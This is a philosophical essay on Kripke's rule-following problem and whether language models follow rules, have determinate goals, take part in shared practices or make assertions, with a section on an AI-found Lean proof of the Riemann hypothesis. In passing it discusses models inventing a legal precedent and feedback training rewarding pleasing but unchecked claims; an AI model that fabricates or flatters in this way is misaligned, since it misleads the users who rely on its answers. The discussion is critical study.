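Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, apply Kripke's problem to whether mathematicians could ever trust a model's proofs. They imagine a future model that has passed every reliability test anyone has set. Because it learned from finitely many examples, it may have picked up a concept that agrees with ours in every case so far but differs in the next one. For example, it might calculate 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1389th line of a proof, where it would get 5. Its understanding of any definition or rule of inference could differ from ours in the same way.

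They make a claim about justification, not about what would make it true that a model follows a rule. They assume that models don't follow rules, and use quus-like functions only to describe how a model's use of a symbol could depart from ours. They compare a reliable model to the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, which can make us as confident as we like that a number is prime without proving it. We could be almost certain that the model's proof is right and still lack the kind of justification that a proof normally gives.

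People also learn from finitely many examples, so one could object that another mathematician might have a deviant concept too. Tanswell and Berg reply that we have a specific reason to worry about models that we don't have about each other. People have similar bodies and cultures, and long experience shows that they rarely extend mathematical concepts in different ways and can easily resolve the differences when they do. Models are more like an alien intelligence, and we already know that they sometimes behave in strange and arbitrary ways.

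This reply is sensible, but it changes the kind of argument Tanswell and Berg are making. Similar biology and a good track record are inductive evidence that someone will go on as we do, and a model could build up a good track record too. Tanswell and Berg say their argument doesn't depend on models remaining unreliable, but their reply to the objection depends partly on how models have behaved so far, and much of the evidence they discuss comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If later models stop behaving strangely, the remaining difference is that people share a biology and a culture. A defender of models can then point out that models learned from human mathematics, which is at least part of that culture.

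Having people check the proofs doesn't fully solve the problem, according to Tanswell and Berg. Mathematicians know what sort of mistakes other mathematicians make, and often read a proof for its main ideas. But a model's mistake could be anywhere, including in routine steps that no competent person would get wrong, and people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to translate it into a formal language. If a language model does this, it may translate a concept wrongly, and the computer could then approve a trivial proof of something other than the intended theorem.

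### The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, and Lean is a widely used language for this. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean.

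The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement, and several checking programs accepted every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

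This avoids the weak point that Tanswell and Berg identified. The proof was already in Lean and experts had examined the statement, so nobody had to trust a model to translate an informal proof. Claude may have an odd concept of a prime number, but the checkers would have rejected any false step that resulted. We can therefore be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true without assuming anything about Claude's concepts.

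They could still fairly complain that the proof doesn't give mathematicians the understanding they want, since nobody can read 17 million lines, but that doesn't cast doubt on whether the theorem is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide in ordinary mathematical language, which Rubinstein has been writing with the help of several models. The second draft, from 22 November, is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen hypotheses to prove.

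We can learn much less from the proof about which rules Claude follows. Lean rejects faulty steps, so the published code would look the same whether Claude had tried a few deviant steps or millions. The code shows that Claude can produce impressive mathematics that accords with Lean's rules. A sceptic can accept this and still ask what would make a different step tomorrow a mistake by Claude's own standard.

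Lean's checkers are machines too, so Kripke's point about malfunctions applies to them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a short spike that year in the number of bugs people found in Lean's central checking program and in other checkers. These count as bugs because the programs didn't do what their programmers wanted. Breitner built one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false one. That formal proof makes an error much less likely, but somebody still had to decide what the checker was supposed to do.

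People also have to decide whether a formal statement means what it should. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and that Lean accepts as well-formed: $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. This version is false because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. A mathematician who knows the theorem can see at once that this isn't what Fermat meant, but Lean can't detect it.

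Sometimes nobody has carefully checked the definitions that a formal proof depends on. In October the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical structures. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

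## Answers that look to other people: community, commitment and a shared world

Smith always forgets to carry. He has no programmers whose intentions could make his answers mistakes, but he has neighbours who can correct him. Many philosophers have concluded that following a rule depends on other people, which is what premise 3 claims about shared practices. To support the argument against determinate goals, they have to show both that nobody could follow a rule alone and that other people help determine which rule Jones follows.

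### Agreement and the grocer

Kripke's sceptical solution lets us go on saying that Jones means addition, although no fact about him makes this true. Kripke denies that a sentence needs a corresponding fact to be meaningful. In passages that Boghossian quotes, Kripke says it is enough that people can roughly specify when they may assert the sentence, and that asserting it has a role in their lives.

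According to Kripke, we say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases. An occasional slip doesn't matter if he seems to be adding the way we do, but answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be too bizarre. On this view, if Jones doesn't give answers like 125, we won't say that he means addition. This reverses the explanation we might have expected, that he says 125 because he means addition.

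Saying so is useful because it tells us whom we can deal with. When you ask a grocer for five apples, you rely on him to count as you do. If he counted in some quus-like way, he might give you two.

The same comparison lets us call Jones's answer wrong because it differs from other people's. If we look at Jones alone, we can say what he is inclined to answer and how confident he feels, but Kripke thinks we can't say that he should have answered differently. Kripke concludes that we can't say that a person considered in isolation means anything.

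### What agreement can't fix

Kripke is not saying that the right answer is whatever the community would give, although he is easily read that way. That claim would be a straight answer to the sceptic, and it would fail for the same reasons as the appeal to Jones's dispositions. The whole human race's answers are finite too, so a quus-like function could fit everything that anyone would ever say. People also share mistakes. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10p. The right answer is 5p, and it would still be 5p if everybody said 10p.

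Kripke denies that the majority's answer defines the right one, so his solution doesn't supply what premise 3 needs. On his view, the community gives people occasions to say that Jones means plus, but it doesn't make that true.

Boghossian, building on points by Warren Goldfarb and Colin McGinn, argues that we don't even need a community for that. We could say that Jones means addition if he has answered most of the questions so far with the sum, a condition that refers only to Jones. Kripke can't object to the word "sum", because he also describes our practice in ordinary words and never doubted that numbers have sums.

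Boghossian adds that Kripke's condition seems to depend on this solitary condition. If I know that I am too drunk to add, I won't refuse to credit Jones with addition just because he disagrees with me. I will require him to agree with me only when I am adding reliably, and then what matters is that he gets the sum right. A defender of Kripke could reply that I can find out whether Jones got it right only by doing the sum myself. That is true, but doing the sum is only my way of checking his answer, and what I require is still that the answer be correct.

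Kripke says he is only describing when people in fact make claims about meaning. Boghossian points out that such a description could show at most that *our* language is communal, not that every possible language must be.

### Whether the solution undermines itself

Kripke's solution also seems to presuppose the rules that it explains away. If there are conditions under which people may say "Jones means addition", those conditions are a rule for using the sentence, and we can ask what makes it the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a sentence that plainly doesn't state a fact. When Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!", he might be using the sentence correctly if he plans to write a fugue, or if he plans to write a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. Kripke's solution needs something to exclude the second condition, but the sceptic has already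 argued that nothing does.

Kripke could instead treat claims about meaning as useful falsehoods. Boghossian refutes this option with a shorter argument. If every claim that a sentence means something is false, then no sentence means anything. But a meaningless sentence can't be false, so the claims about meaning wouldn't be false either.

Anandi Hattiangadi raises a related objection to Allan Gibbard, who thinks that claims about meaning express plans. In ethics, someone might explain the claim that stealing is wrong as expressing a plan not to steal. That explanation assumes that the plan has a definite content, so it can't also explain content. Gibbard replies that being good might consist in being pleasurable, which is a natural property, even if saying so expresses an attitude, and that meaning might work the same way. But then some natural property would settle what Jones means, and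 Kripke's sceptic denies that any does.

Kripke's best defence is that he, like everyone else, has to use language to describe a practice, and that a sceptic could misread any description. This is fair, but it doesn't answer his critics, who object that, on his view, no fact determines what would count as using those words correctly. Wright (1984) thinks that even if the sceptical argument succeeds, there is strong reason to doubt that the solution is coherent.

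George Wilson tries to rescue the solution by reading it as a new account of facts about meaning. On this account, our continued use of a word gradually settles what we mean by it. Alexander Miller thinks the sceptic can attack this view too. Wilson's view also makes mistakes hard to understand. If nothing settles the answer to a new sum until people respond, it is unclear how the first person to respond could get it wrong.

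### Robinson Crusoe

Imagine a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone since infancy. He cuts a notch in a post every morning and makes every tenth notch deeper. One day he notices eleven shallow notches in a row and recuts the tenth. He seems to be following a rule and correcting a mistake, although nobody has ever agreed or disagreed with him.

Kripke replies that he never meant to exclude Crusoe. When we say that Crusoe follows rules, we take him into our community and apply our own tests to him, which we can do however far away he lives. Kripke rules out saying that someone follows a rule while considering that person in isolation, a mistake we could also make about a man in a crowded city.

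This reply saves Kripke from an implausible result, but it lets Crusoe join our community merely because we judge that he goes on as we would. He doesn't have to meet us, learn from us or know that we exist, and he would cut the same notches even if no ship ever passed. So a defender of premise 3 can't cite Kripke to show that a rule-follower must *share in* a practice.

The stricter communitarian view holds that following a rule requires belonging to a community whose members apply the rule in the same way and correct one another. Norman Malcolm defends this view as a reading of Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, where he argues that one person's actions, even public ones, can't fix what a rule means. His opponent Peter Hacker calls this interpretation demonstrably mistaken. Malcolm's view implies that the lifelong Crusoe has only habits, including recutting notches.

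One argument for this is that Crusoe has nobody to notice if he changes. In *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, Pears asks whether Crusoe's use of his words might have slipped during his solitary years without his noticing. Neighbours would help him notice, since they are unlikely all to slip in the same way at once. But the use of a word can slip only from an earlier standard. Defoe's Crusoe learned English before his shipwreck, so a communitarian can say that he brought the standard with him. If a lifelong Crusoe's use of his notches can slip, however, he must have had a standard of his own, which the communitarian denies.

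The failure of the answers that look only at Jones also doesn't show that a community is necessary. Azzouni argues in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following* that solitary Crusoes can do real mathematics even if Kripke's objections to dispositional theories succeed.

### Commitments and entitlements

Robert Brandom thinks other people matter because they hold us responsible for what we say. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he says that speakers who make a claim commit themselves to something, and that others can always ask whether they are entitled to it. Understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle them to it, and what is incompatible with it.

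Suppose Ana tells Ben that the parcel arrived this morning. Ben takes her to be committed to other claims too, such as that the parcel is no longer in the van. When he asks how she knows, she says she signed for it, and he accepts that this entitles her to her claim. Then he sees that the courier's website lists the parcel as still in Leeds. If the website is right, the parcel hasn't arrived, so Ana has to withdraw her claim or explain the conflict. She says that the website updates overnight. Ben is satisfied and tells Carla that the parcel has arrived. If Carla challenges him, he can refer her to Ana.

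Ana and Ben each keep track of what the other is committed and entitled to. On Brandom's view, their word "arrived" means what it does because of which commitments and entitlements it is proper to attribute to someone who uses it. Someone who saw no conflict between saying that a parcel has arrived here and saying that it is still in Leeds wouldn't mean *arrived* by the word.

Brandom doesn't count every useful signal as a claim. At the start of the *Philosophical Investigations*, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one. Brandom describes this as vocal but not truly verbal, because neither of them can give or ask for reasons. He also thinks a person can order someone to shut the door only in a practice where people can say that the door is shut.

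In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom rejects two simpler accounts of the standards that govern such moves. The standards can't all be explicit instructions, because that would lead to the regress Wittgenstein found in interpretations. Some must exist in what people do before anyone puts them into words. But they can't be mere regularities in behaviour either. If they were, Wittgenstein's pupil could never make a mistake, because whatever he writes after 1000 fits *some* regularity.

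Brandom instead holds that standards are implicit in how people treat what others say and do. He takes from Hegel the idea that there were no commitments or obligations before people began to treat each other as having them. Ben assesses Ana's claims from his own point of view and she assesses his from hers, but neither of them automatically has the last word, and neither does the community as a whole. Brandom can therefore say that the ball costs 5p even if everyone thinks it costs 10p.

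The most serious objection is that a pattern of challenges and withdrawals also fits more than one rule. Ana and Ben have always treated "arrived here" and "still in Leeds" as incompatible, but their rule might make the two incompatible only for parcels sent before 2040. Every challenge they have made so far fits both this rule and the ordinary one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if we describe what people do without using any notion of meaning, it is hard to see how adding that some of it is proper and some improper could single out one interpretation. Brandom used much the same argument against the view that regularities in behaviour determine rules.

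He can reply that he never meant to start from bare behaviour, because treating someone as committed can itself be correct or incorrect. The proper way to keep track of Ana's commitments may already exclude the rule about 2040. But then the account relies on a standard that distinguishes the two rules without explaining where that standard came from. The account still describes well what people do when they make claims, and it gives strong reasons to think they must be answerable for those claims. It gives much less support to the idea that answerability determines whether someone means plus rather than quus.

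It also supports premise 3 only for some goals. Brandom allows that a stalking predator, and even a radar-guided missile, is directed at its target in a practical way without being able to give reasons. He thinks the states of a goal-seeking system already involve a kind of correctness. Only goals whose content someone could state in a claim would need the practice that Ana and Ben share.

### Two speakers and a common cause

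Donald Davidson's account begins with the problem of identifying what someone is responding to. When a child sees a table and says "table", the table helps cause her response, but so do the light it reflects and the pattern on her retina. If we look only at the child, we have no obvious reason to pick one of these causes as what her word is about. If an adult also sees the table and notices how the child responds to it, the causes of their two responses meet at the table, so the table is a natural candidate for what they are both responding to. Davidson called this arrangement triangulation.

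It also provides a basis for the idea of error. If the child says "table" and the adult says "bench", they have responded differently to the same thing, and each can wonder who is right. Claudine Verheggen has developed this into an argument about what having a language requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, she argues that words can have standards of correctness only for someone who is aware that they might be mistaken, and that this awareness can come only from talking with another person about a world they share.

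The talking is essential, because two lions hunting a gazelle also respond to the gazelle and to each other, and this doesn't show that either has the idea of a mistake. A common cause also doesn't settle what two creatures are responding to. Brandom recalls his young son complaining that a park sign showing a Scottish terrier with a line through it could mean no Scotties, no dogs, no pets or no animals. The child and the adult who both respond to a table could be responding to it as a table, as furniture or as something flat. Speakers can settle which by asking questions and disagreeing.

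Davidson and Verheggen hold an interpersonal view, on which a person can have a first language only if they have used some of its words to communicate with someone else. The communitarian view also requires speakers to mean by their words what members of some community mean by them. For example, one twin might call every dog "wuff" while the other calls every dog "baba", yet they understand each other perfectly and argue about whether the animal across the road is a dog. On the interpersonal view both twins can have a language, although they have no usage in common. Defoe's Crusoe can have one too, because he talked to people before his shipwreck, but a Crusoe who has been alone all his life can't.

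The lifelong Crusoe also raises the best objection, because it isn't clear why he couldn't learn about mistakes from the world alone, as when he expects a berry to be sweet and finds it bitter. Verheggen can reply that surprise isn't enough. A dog that finds its bowl empty changes its expectations, but it may never think that it judged *wrongly*. To think that, Crusoe must distinguish how things are from how he takes them to be, and someone else's different opinion would give him that contrast. But his own opinion yesterday may also differ from his opinion today, so this reply doesn't establish that only another person could give him the idea of error.

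Even if Verheggen is right about what speakers need, triangulation doesn't settle which rule they follow. Two people who both meant quus could talk without difficulty about heaps of fewer than 57 apples. Verheggen accepts that speakers who discuss a shared world already have thoughts with content, and concludes that nobody can explain meaning in more basic terms. So Verheggen offers a necessary condition for meaning plus, and doesn't try to explain what meaning plus consists in.

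Verheggen's condition would still help the argument against determinate goals. Premise 3 requires either a shared practice or contact with what one's words are about, whereas triangulation requires both another speaker and a shared world. A defender of the argument who accepted the condition would need to show only that the model lacked one of these two.

### Resolving disagreements

Pettit, in *Pettit’s Wittgenstein*, tries to explain how a rule can guide somebody trying to follow it, as well as what makes their answers right or wrong. This is hardest for properties that a person can't define, such as being red or being a game, because there is no formula to consult. People mostly apply words for these properties out of habit, but they remain in control as long as they notice when something seems wrong. If you bite into what you took for a tomato and it tastes spicy, you look again and realise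 that it is a pepper.

In an account that Pettit has defended in various versions since 1990, Jones sees a few red things and is then inclined to group certain other things with them. This inclination lets him pick out a property without defining it, but it can mislead him. A scarf might look red in the shop and brown outside, or red to Jones and orange to his sister. In either case he assumes something has interfered with one of the judgments, and he looks for it. Perhaps the shop has coloured lamps, or his sister is wearing tinted glasses. The rule for "red" is the one his inclination matches when it is free of the kinds of interference that people would discount in this way.

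This improves on Warren's appeal to normal conditions, because nobody has to list those conditions beforehand. People discover that coloured lamps interfere with judgments of colour when they try to explain why their judgments differ.

In his recent work, Pettit builds up to this practice from simpler ones. A pigeon can learn to peck at pear-shaped boxes for food without having any idea of the shape as a general kind. But people who set out together to gather a certain sort of plant must each have that sort in mind and assume that the others do too. They might also start calling out "tigroo" whenever they see a certain kind of animal. Pettit argues that even this could fall short of following a common rule. If one of them says "tigroo" and another disagrees, they might just shrug and give up the hunt, as if each had a private standard that they couldn't fail to meet. To follow a common rule,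 they have to care about the disagreement and take it to mean that somebody has gone wrong. Pettit says that the further practice involved is teaching and learning. This might help because a pupil has to treat her own answer as one that could be wrong.

A sceptic will ask what makes it true that Jones and his sister disagree at all. "Red" and "orange" conflict only if the two of them are following compatible rules, and that is the kind of fact we were trying to explain. Pettit can answer that they begin by presuming a common rule, and that finding the tinted glasses vindicates the presumption. This answer is reasonable when they do find such an explanation. But people with similar brains might never disagree about a case in which all of them depart from addition, and nobody will ever disagree about numbers too long for anyone to consider. Resolving disagreements can expose many mistakes that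 a single person's dispositions would hide, but it doesn't rule out every deviant rule.

It is also doubtful that the practice needs other people. Jones was alone when he compared the scarf in the shop with the scarf outside, and so was Crusoe when he corrected his notches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pettit's 1990 view as requiring interaction with others in at least some cases of rule-following, though not necessarily all. In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. The comparison fits someone who has only memories to check, but Crusoe can also check his memory against the post.

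### What each account asks of a participant

Premise 3 is hard to defend as a claim about what selects one rule, because none of these four accounts excludes every deviant rule without relying on standards or meanings that speakers already have. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about what someone needs to be capable of mistakes, but the accounts disagree about what that is.

| Account | Agreement | Correction | Being held to account | Shared objects | Memory over time |
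|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke | Yes, in enough cases | Others can call an answer wrong | Only in that others may stop crediting the person with the rule | Not required | No special role |
| Brandom | Not required; speakers may disagree about what follows from a claim | Yes, through challenges and reasons | Yes, and the person must hold others to account too | Needed for claims about what people see and do | Yes, to keep track of commitments |
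| Davidson and Verheggen | Some shared beliefs, but not shared usage | Yes, with an awareness that one could be wrong | Only as far as settling a disagreement requires it | Yes | Enough to recognise similar cases |
| Pettit | Not at first, but the person must try to reach it | Yes, by looking for whatever interfered | The person must treat a disagreement as needing an explanation | Yes, since the judgments must concern the same thing | Yes, to compare earlier and later judgments |

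## Whether language models take part in shared practices

According to premise 4 of the argument against determinate goals, a model trained only on text takes no part in shared practices and has no contact with what its words are about. Whether the first claim is true depends on what taking part requires and on the kind of system. A base model continues whatever text it receives. A post-trained assistant answers users and responds when they object. A long-running agent also uses tools and may keep notes from one session to the next.

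Kripke's requirement is the easiest to meet. On his account, we say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough. He was willing to apply this test even to a Crusoe who had never met anybody. A base model that gets most short sums right passes this test. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, reach a similar result for words in general, using Paul Horwich's theory that a word gets its meaning from the regularity that explains how people use it, even if nobody can state that regularity. Because training exposes a chatbot to so many sentences, they think one could claim that most kinds of words mean almost exactly the same for the chatbot as for the community.

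Brandom and Pettit also require memory. If Ana tells Ben that the parcel has arrived and later says that it is in Leeds, he can object only if he remembers what she said first. An assistant can remember earlier statements within one conversation, because the earlier messages are part of its input. It keeps nothing after the conversation ends unless the developers have stored it. An agent with a file of notes can bring up in June what a user told it in May. Memory therefore separates the agent from the other two systems, but developers can add it. It is harder to say whether a model and its user can talk about the same objects, because that depends on whether the model's words refer to anything.

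Philosophers disagree most about the remaining requirements, which are correction and being held to account.

### The case that models only conform

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues from Brandom's theory that language models do not take part in shared practices. (The "space of reasons" is Wilfrid Sellars's name for the network of justifications that connects claims.) Sambrotta (2026) explains and defends this argument in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. A model's output may fit the inferential relations between claims perfectly, but on Brandom's theory those relations exist only because speakers hold one another to them. In Sambrotta's view, a model has learned only which words tend to follow which. It has learned that "the streets are wet" often comes after "it has been raining", but not that the rain is a reason to believe the streets are wet.

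The contrast between statistics and reasons can't support this conclusion alone. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, but we can't infer from this what the network has to learn to predict it. A student might learn logic because it is the best way to predict the answers at the back of a logic textbook. We could also describe a child's brain as adjusting to how often certain sounds occur together, but it wouldn't follow that the child never learns what counts as a reason.

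Sambrotta's argument is stronger on how people treat the speaker. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having committed herself to something and expect her to answer for it. Sambrotta thinks developers do nothing like this when they adjust a model's weights.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, bases the argument entirely on how people treat the speaker, so it doesn't matter how the model works inside. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent and it invents one. Only people can decide that the answer is wrong, since the standards come from human practices. If the lawyer cites the case in court, the judge will fine the lawyer, not the chatbot. And if nobody had read the answer, it would have had no standing. Fenoglio argues that these three conditions hold however capable the model is, and that a better model only makes people more likely to forget them.

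Fenoglio calls the criterion "positional". On this view, to make a commitment is to occupy a place in a practice where others can challenge you and make you bear the consequences, and no test of a model's behaviour could show that it occupies such a place. This fairly describes how most people and institutions treat chatbots today, but not whether they are right to do so. Some legal systems have refused to hear testimony from women, who had no standing as witnesses yet meant what they said and could be mistaken about it. If participants confer standing, a speaker may lack it more because of their attitudes than because of anything about the speaker. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a place.

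Fenoglio also relies on Kripke for the claim that no fact about an isolated system determines the correct way to continue. But adding a community doesn't exclude every deviant rule either. The three conditions explain who has to answer for a chatbot's output, but Premise 3 requires something that settles what the output means or what would satisfy a goal.

### The case that models can take part

Ryan Simonelli belongs to the same philosophical tradition but draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Sapience without Sentience* (2026). He holds that to possess a concept is to master the role a word plays in inferences. Text is full of inferences, so training on text could in principle be enough for a model to possess any concept we have. Someone blind from birth can know that scarlet things are red and that nothing is red and green all over, and on this view a model could learn the same from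 reading. Simonelli distinguishes *sapience*, or conceptual understanding, from *sentience*, or awareness, and thinks a model could have sapience without any sentience.

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also starts from Brandom and argues that an AI system belongs in the space of reasons as long as it can play what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. On this view, the extreme complexity of neural networks is no obstacle. That seems right, since we understand other people without examining their neurons.

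Both arguments depend on what it takes to master an inference or play the game. If producing and accepting the right inferences is enough, current assistants do this well on a very wide range of subjects. Sambrotta would object that a player must also be bound by the moves, and that behaviour can't show this. But Ben relies only on Ana's behaviour when he decides that she is committed to what she says about the parcel. A critic who won't accept the same evidence from a model should explain what else Ben knows about Ana. He knows that she is human, grew up among speakers, and will probably still be there tomorrow, but it isn't obvious which of these facts matters.

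One sign that a speaker takes part in a shared practice is that they stop relying on a claim after withdrawing it. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested something like this using a short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad pressed the model to use more moral language, then told it to suppose that a study had contradicted one of its optimistic assumptions. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". A single answer is very little evidence about models in general, but the test is a good one, and researchers could run it on thousands of answers by checking whether a withdrawn claim turns up again in the advice that follows.

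The philosopher Peter Wolfendale takes a position between the two sides. According to a summary on Doug Belshaw's blog, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*, he compares a model's output to a rumour. No one person composed a rumour in its present form or meant anything by it, but people can still interpret it, question it and trace it back to what others have said. Wolfendale accepts that models have no communicative goals of their own, and that we can change a person's views by asking for their reasons, which we can't do with current models. But he thinks taking part in a practice is a matter of degree, and that people who gossip or talk carelessly don't always take part fully either.

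These philosophers disagree about premises 3 and 4. Sambrotta and Fenoglio accept premise 4 and at least the part of premise 3 about practices. Simonelli and Marchettoni reject premise 4 because they think a system can qualify through what it can do with words. Horwich would reject premise 3 because he thinks regularities of use are enough for meaning, without any norms already in force. Wolfendale's comparison suggests another reason to reject premise 3, that words can have content because of a practice even when whatever produces them isn't a full participant in it.

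This last suggestion helps explain how a model's sentences could have determinate meanings more than how the model could have determinate goals. The rumour that a bank is about to fail has fairly definite content, but a rumour has no goals. Similarly, "I want to keep you informed" might get its meaning from English speakers even if the model that produced it had no such goal. A defence of determinate goals based on Wolfendale's idea has to connect the borrowed meaning of the words to a state that guides what the model does.

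### Post-training as correction

Pretraining involves no correction by other speakers, because nobody assesses what the model writes. Post-training is a better candidate for such correction. Suppose a model produces two answers to a question about a medicine, and a paid rater prefers the one that warns against drinking alcohol. Developers often train a second network to predict such preferences, then adjust the model's weights so that its answers get higher predicted scores, without the model and the rater ever conversing.

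Raters may not be judging whether an answer is true. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes training on human feedback as combining politeness to people with indifference to the truth of what the model says. If a model with no access to a calendar writes "The meeting is at 3 PM", it states as fact something it has no way to check. A user who wants a quick answer may well prefer this to "I don't know". The criticism applies to ratings based on what pleases people, but much less to the rest of post-training. A program that fails its tests gets a low score however politely the model presents it, and raters with access to the calendar could mark the answer about the meeting wrong.

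During training, a model can't contest the rater's verdict. If the rater was wrong about the medicine, the weights change anyway. A child who hears that a whale is a fish can object that it has lungs, and sometimes the adult concedes. An assistant can raise the same objection with a user, who may accept it, but that conversation doesn't change the weights unless the company later trains on it.

A model can't contest corrections during training, but neither can a one-year-old, so how much this matters depends on which stage of childhood we compare with training. As Janović and Babič explain, Sellars saw that children couldn't learn their first language by understanding its rules. He proposed that competent speakers reward some of a child's responses and discourage others until the child's behaviour fits the rules. He called the result *pattern-governed* behaviour. The child doesn't yet know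 the rules, but it is no accident that she conforms to them, because her trainers know them. Only later can she use the rules to criticise herself and others.

Janović and Babič accept that a chatbot's behaviour is pattern-governed, and contrast the child, whose behaviour is shaped by her community, with the chatbot, whose behaviour is shaped by a learning algorithm. But people write the demonstrations and judge many of the answers used in training, so the chatbot also learns from a community without meeting it, like someone who learns Croatian by post from a tutor who marks the exercises. The stronger contrast is that the child goes on to judge others' behaviour herself. Developers do use models to judge other models' answers, so some models already do part of a trainer's work. It remains disputed whether they apply a standard or only reproduce the pattern of earlier judgments.

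Horwich considered another condition for following a rule, that speakers sometimes correct their first inclinations. Janović and Babič think language models do badly here because they revise their output only when someone prompts them to. This no longer describes the leading models, which often write out their reasoning before answering and correct mistakes along the way. Horwich doubted that self-correction was necessary. It also doesn't guarantee that the speaker applies the right standard, since Smith drops the 1 again whenever he checks a sum.

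An earlier paper, *If God Looked Into AIs* (Sambrotta, 2023), argues that the main difficulty is that people can't punish or reward a machine. On this view, others must be able to train a speaker by praise and blame for the speaker to learn inferential rules, and machines can't appreciate praise or blame as such. This fits awkwardly with the paper's claim that understanding language doesn't require any particular subjective experience. If a model could understand "red" without seeing anything, it is unclear why it would have to mind being blamed to understand "therefore". Sambrotta could answer that blame matters because it makes the speaker responsible, not because of how it feels. But then we need to know what, other than feeling blame, would make a model responsible, and post-training already changes what a model does in response to its failures.

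Another difference is that a child who learns that whales are mammals will usually still know it next week, whereas when a user corrects an assistant, its weights stay the same for the next user. An agent that writes the correction in its notes is more like the child, though it may still repeat the mistake if it doesn't check them, as a forgetful person would.

### Who asserts what a chatbot writes

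Assertion is a useful test case because someone who asserts something usually becomes answerable for its truth. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give several reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. People use chatbots partly because their output is informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, since we worry about a false statement in a medical answer but not in a short story we asked for. And they defend and explain what they have written, and retract it when someone shows that it is unsupported.

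Williams and Bayne also take the objections seriously. A chatbot may not understand its sentences or may lack the beliefs and intentions that assertion requires. On some accounts, a speaker must intend the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to do, which requires thinking about other minds. The objection most relevant to shared practices is that the norms of assertion may not apply to chatbots.

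Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, give a precise version of this last objection. They hold that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it talks to can sanction it. A base model may fail the first requirement because its outputs have only the function of being probable continuations of a text. A model fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think people still can't sanction such a model.

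On Butlin and Viebahn's account, as Williams and Bayne describe it, sanctions work through credibility. The audience must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and training on human feedback arguably makes a model sensitive to their judgments. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate why the third condition matters with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to losing credibility, but the loss isn't bad for it, and nobody would say that it asserts the temperature. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, before anything could be bad for it.

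The thermometer example is good evidence that responding to complaints isn't enough. It is less clear that the thermometer falls short because it has nothing to lose, since it also can't explain its reading or recognize that the reading conflicts with another claim. Requiring that a system have something to lose is also of little use in arguing that models have no determinate goals. If a system can be sanctioned only when it cares about something, we have to know whether a model has goals or values before we can tell whether it can be sanctioned. It would therefore be circular to conclude that a model has no values because nobody can sanction it.

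Philip Nickel's solution is that somebody else makes the assertion. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She speaks the words, but he is making the request and is responsible for it. This works well for an airline's chatbot that tells a customer about refunds, since the airline put it there to speak to customers, but it works badly for a general assistant. If you ask one about the history of Chad, it is hard to find anyone whose claim it is passing on. The company's staff may have no opinion, and you didn't make the claim yourself. Williams and Bayne consider this a potentially fatal problem.

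Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, agrees that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a gap in responsibility. A speaker is responsible to the particular person who relied on what they said, so a general duty on companies to make safe products doesn't fill the gap. Löhr thinks the chatbot itself seems the best candidate to bear this responsibility, which means that either chatbots don't really speak or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility to include them.

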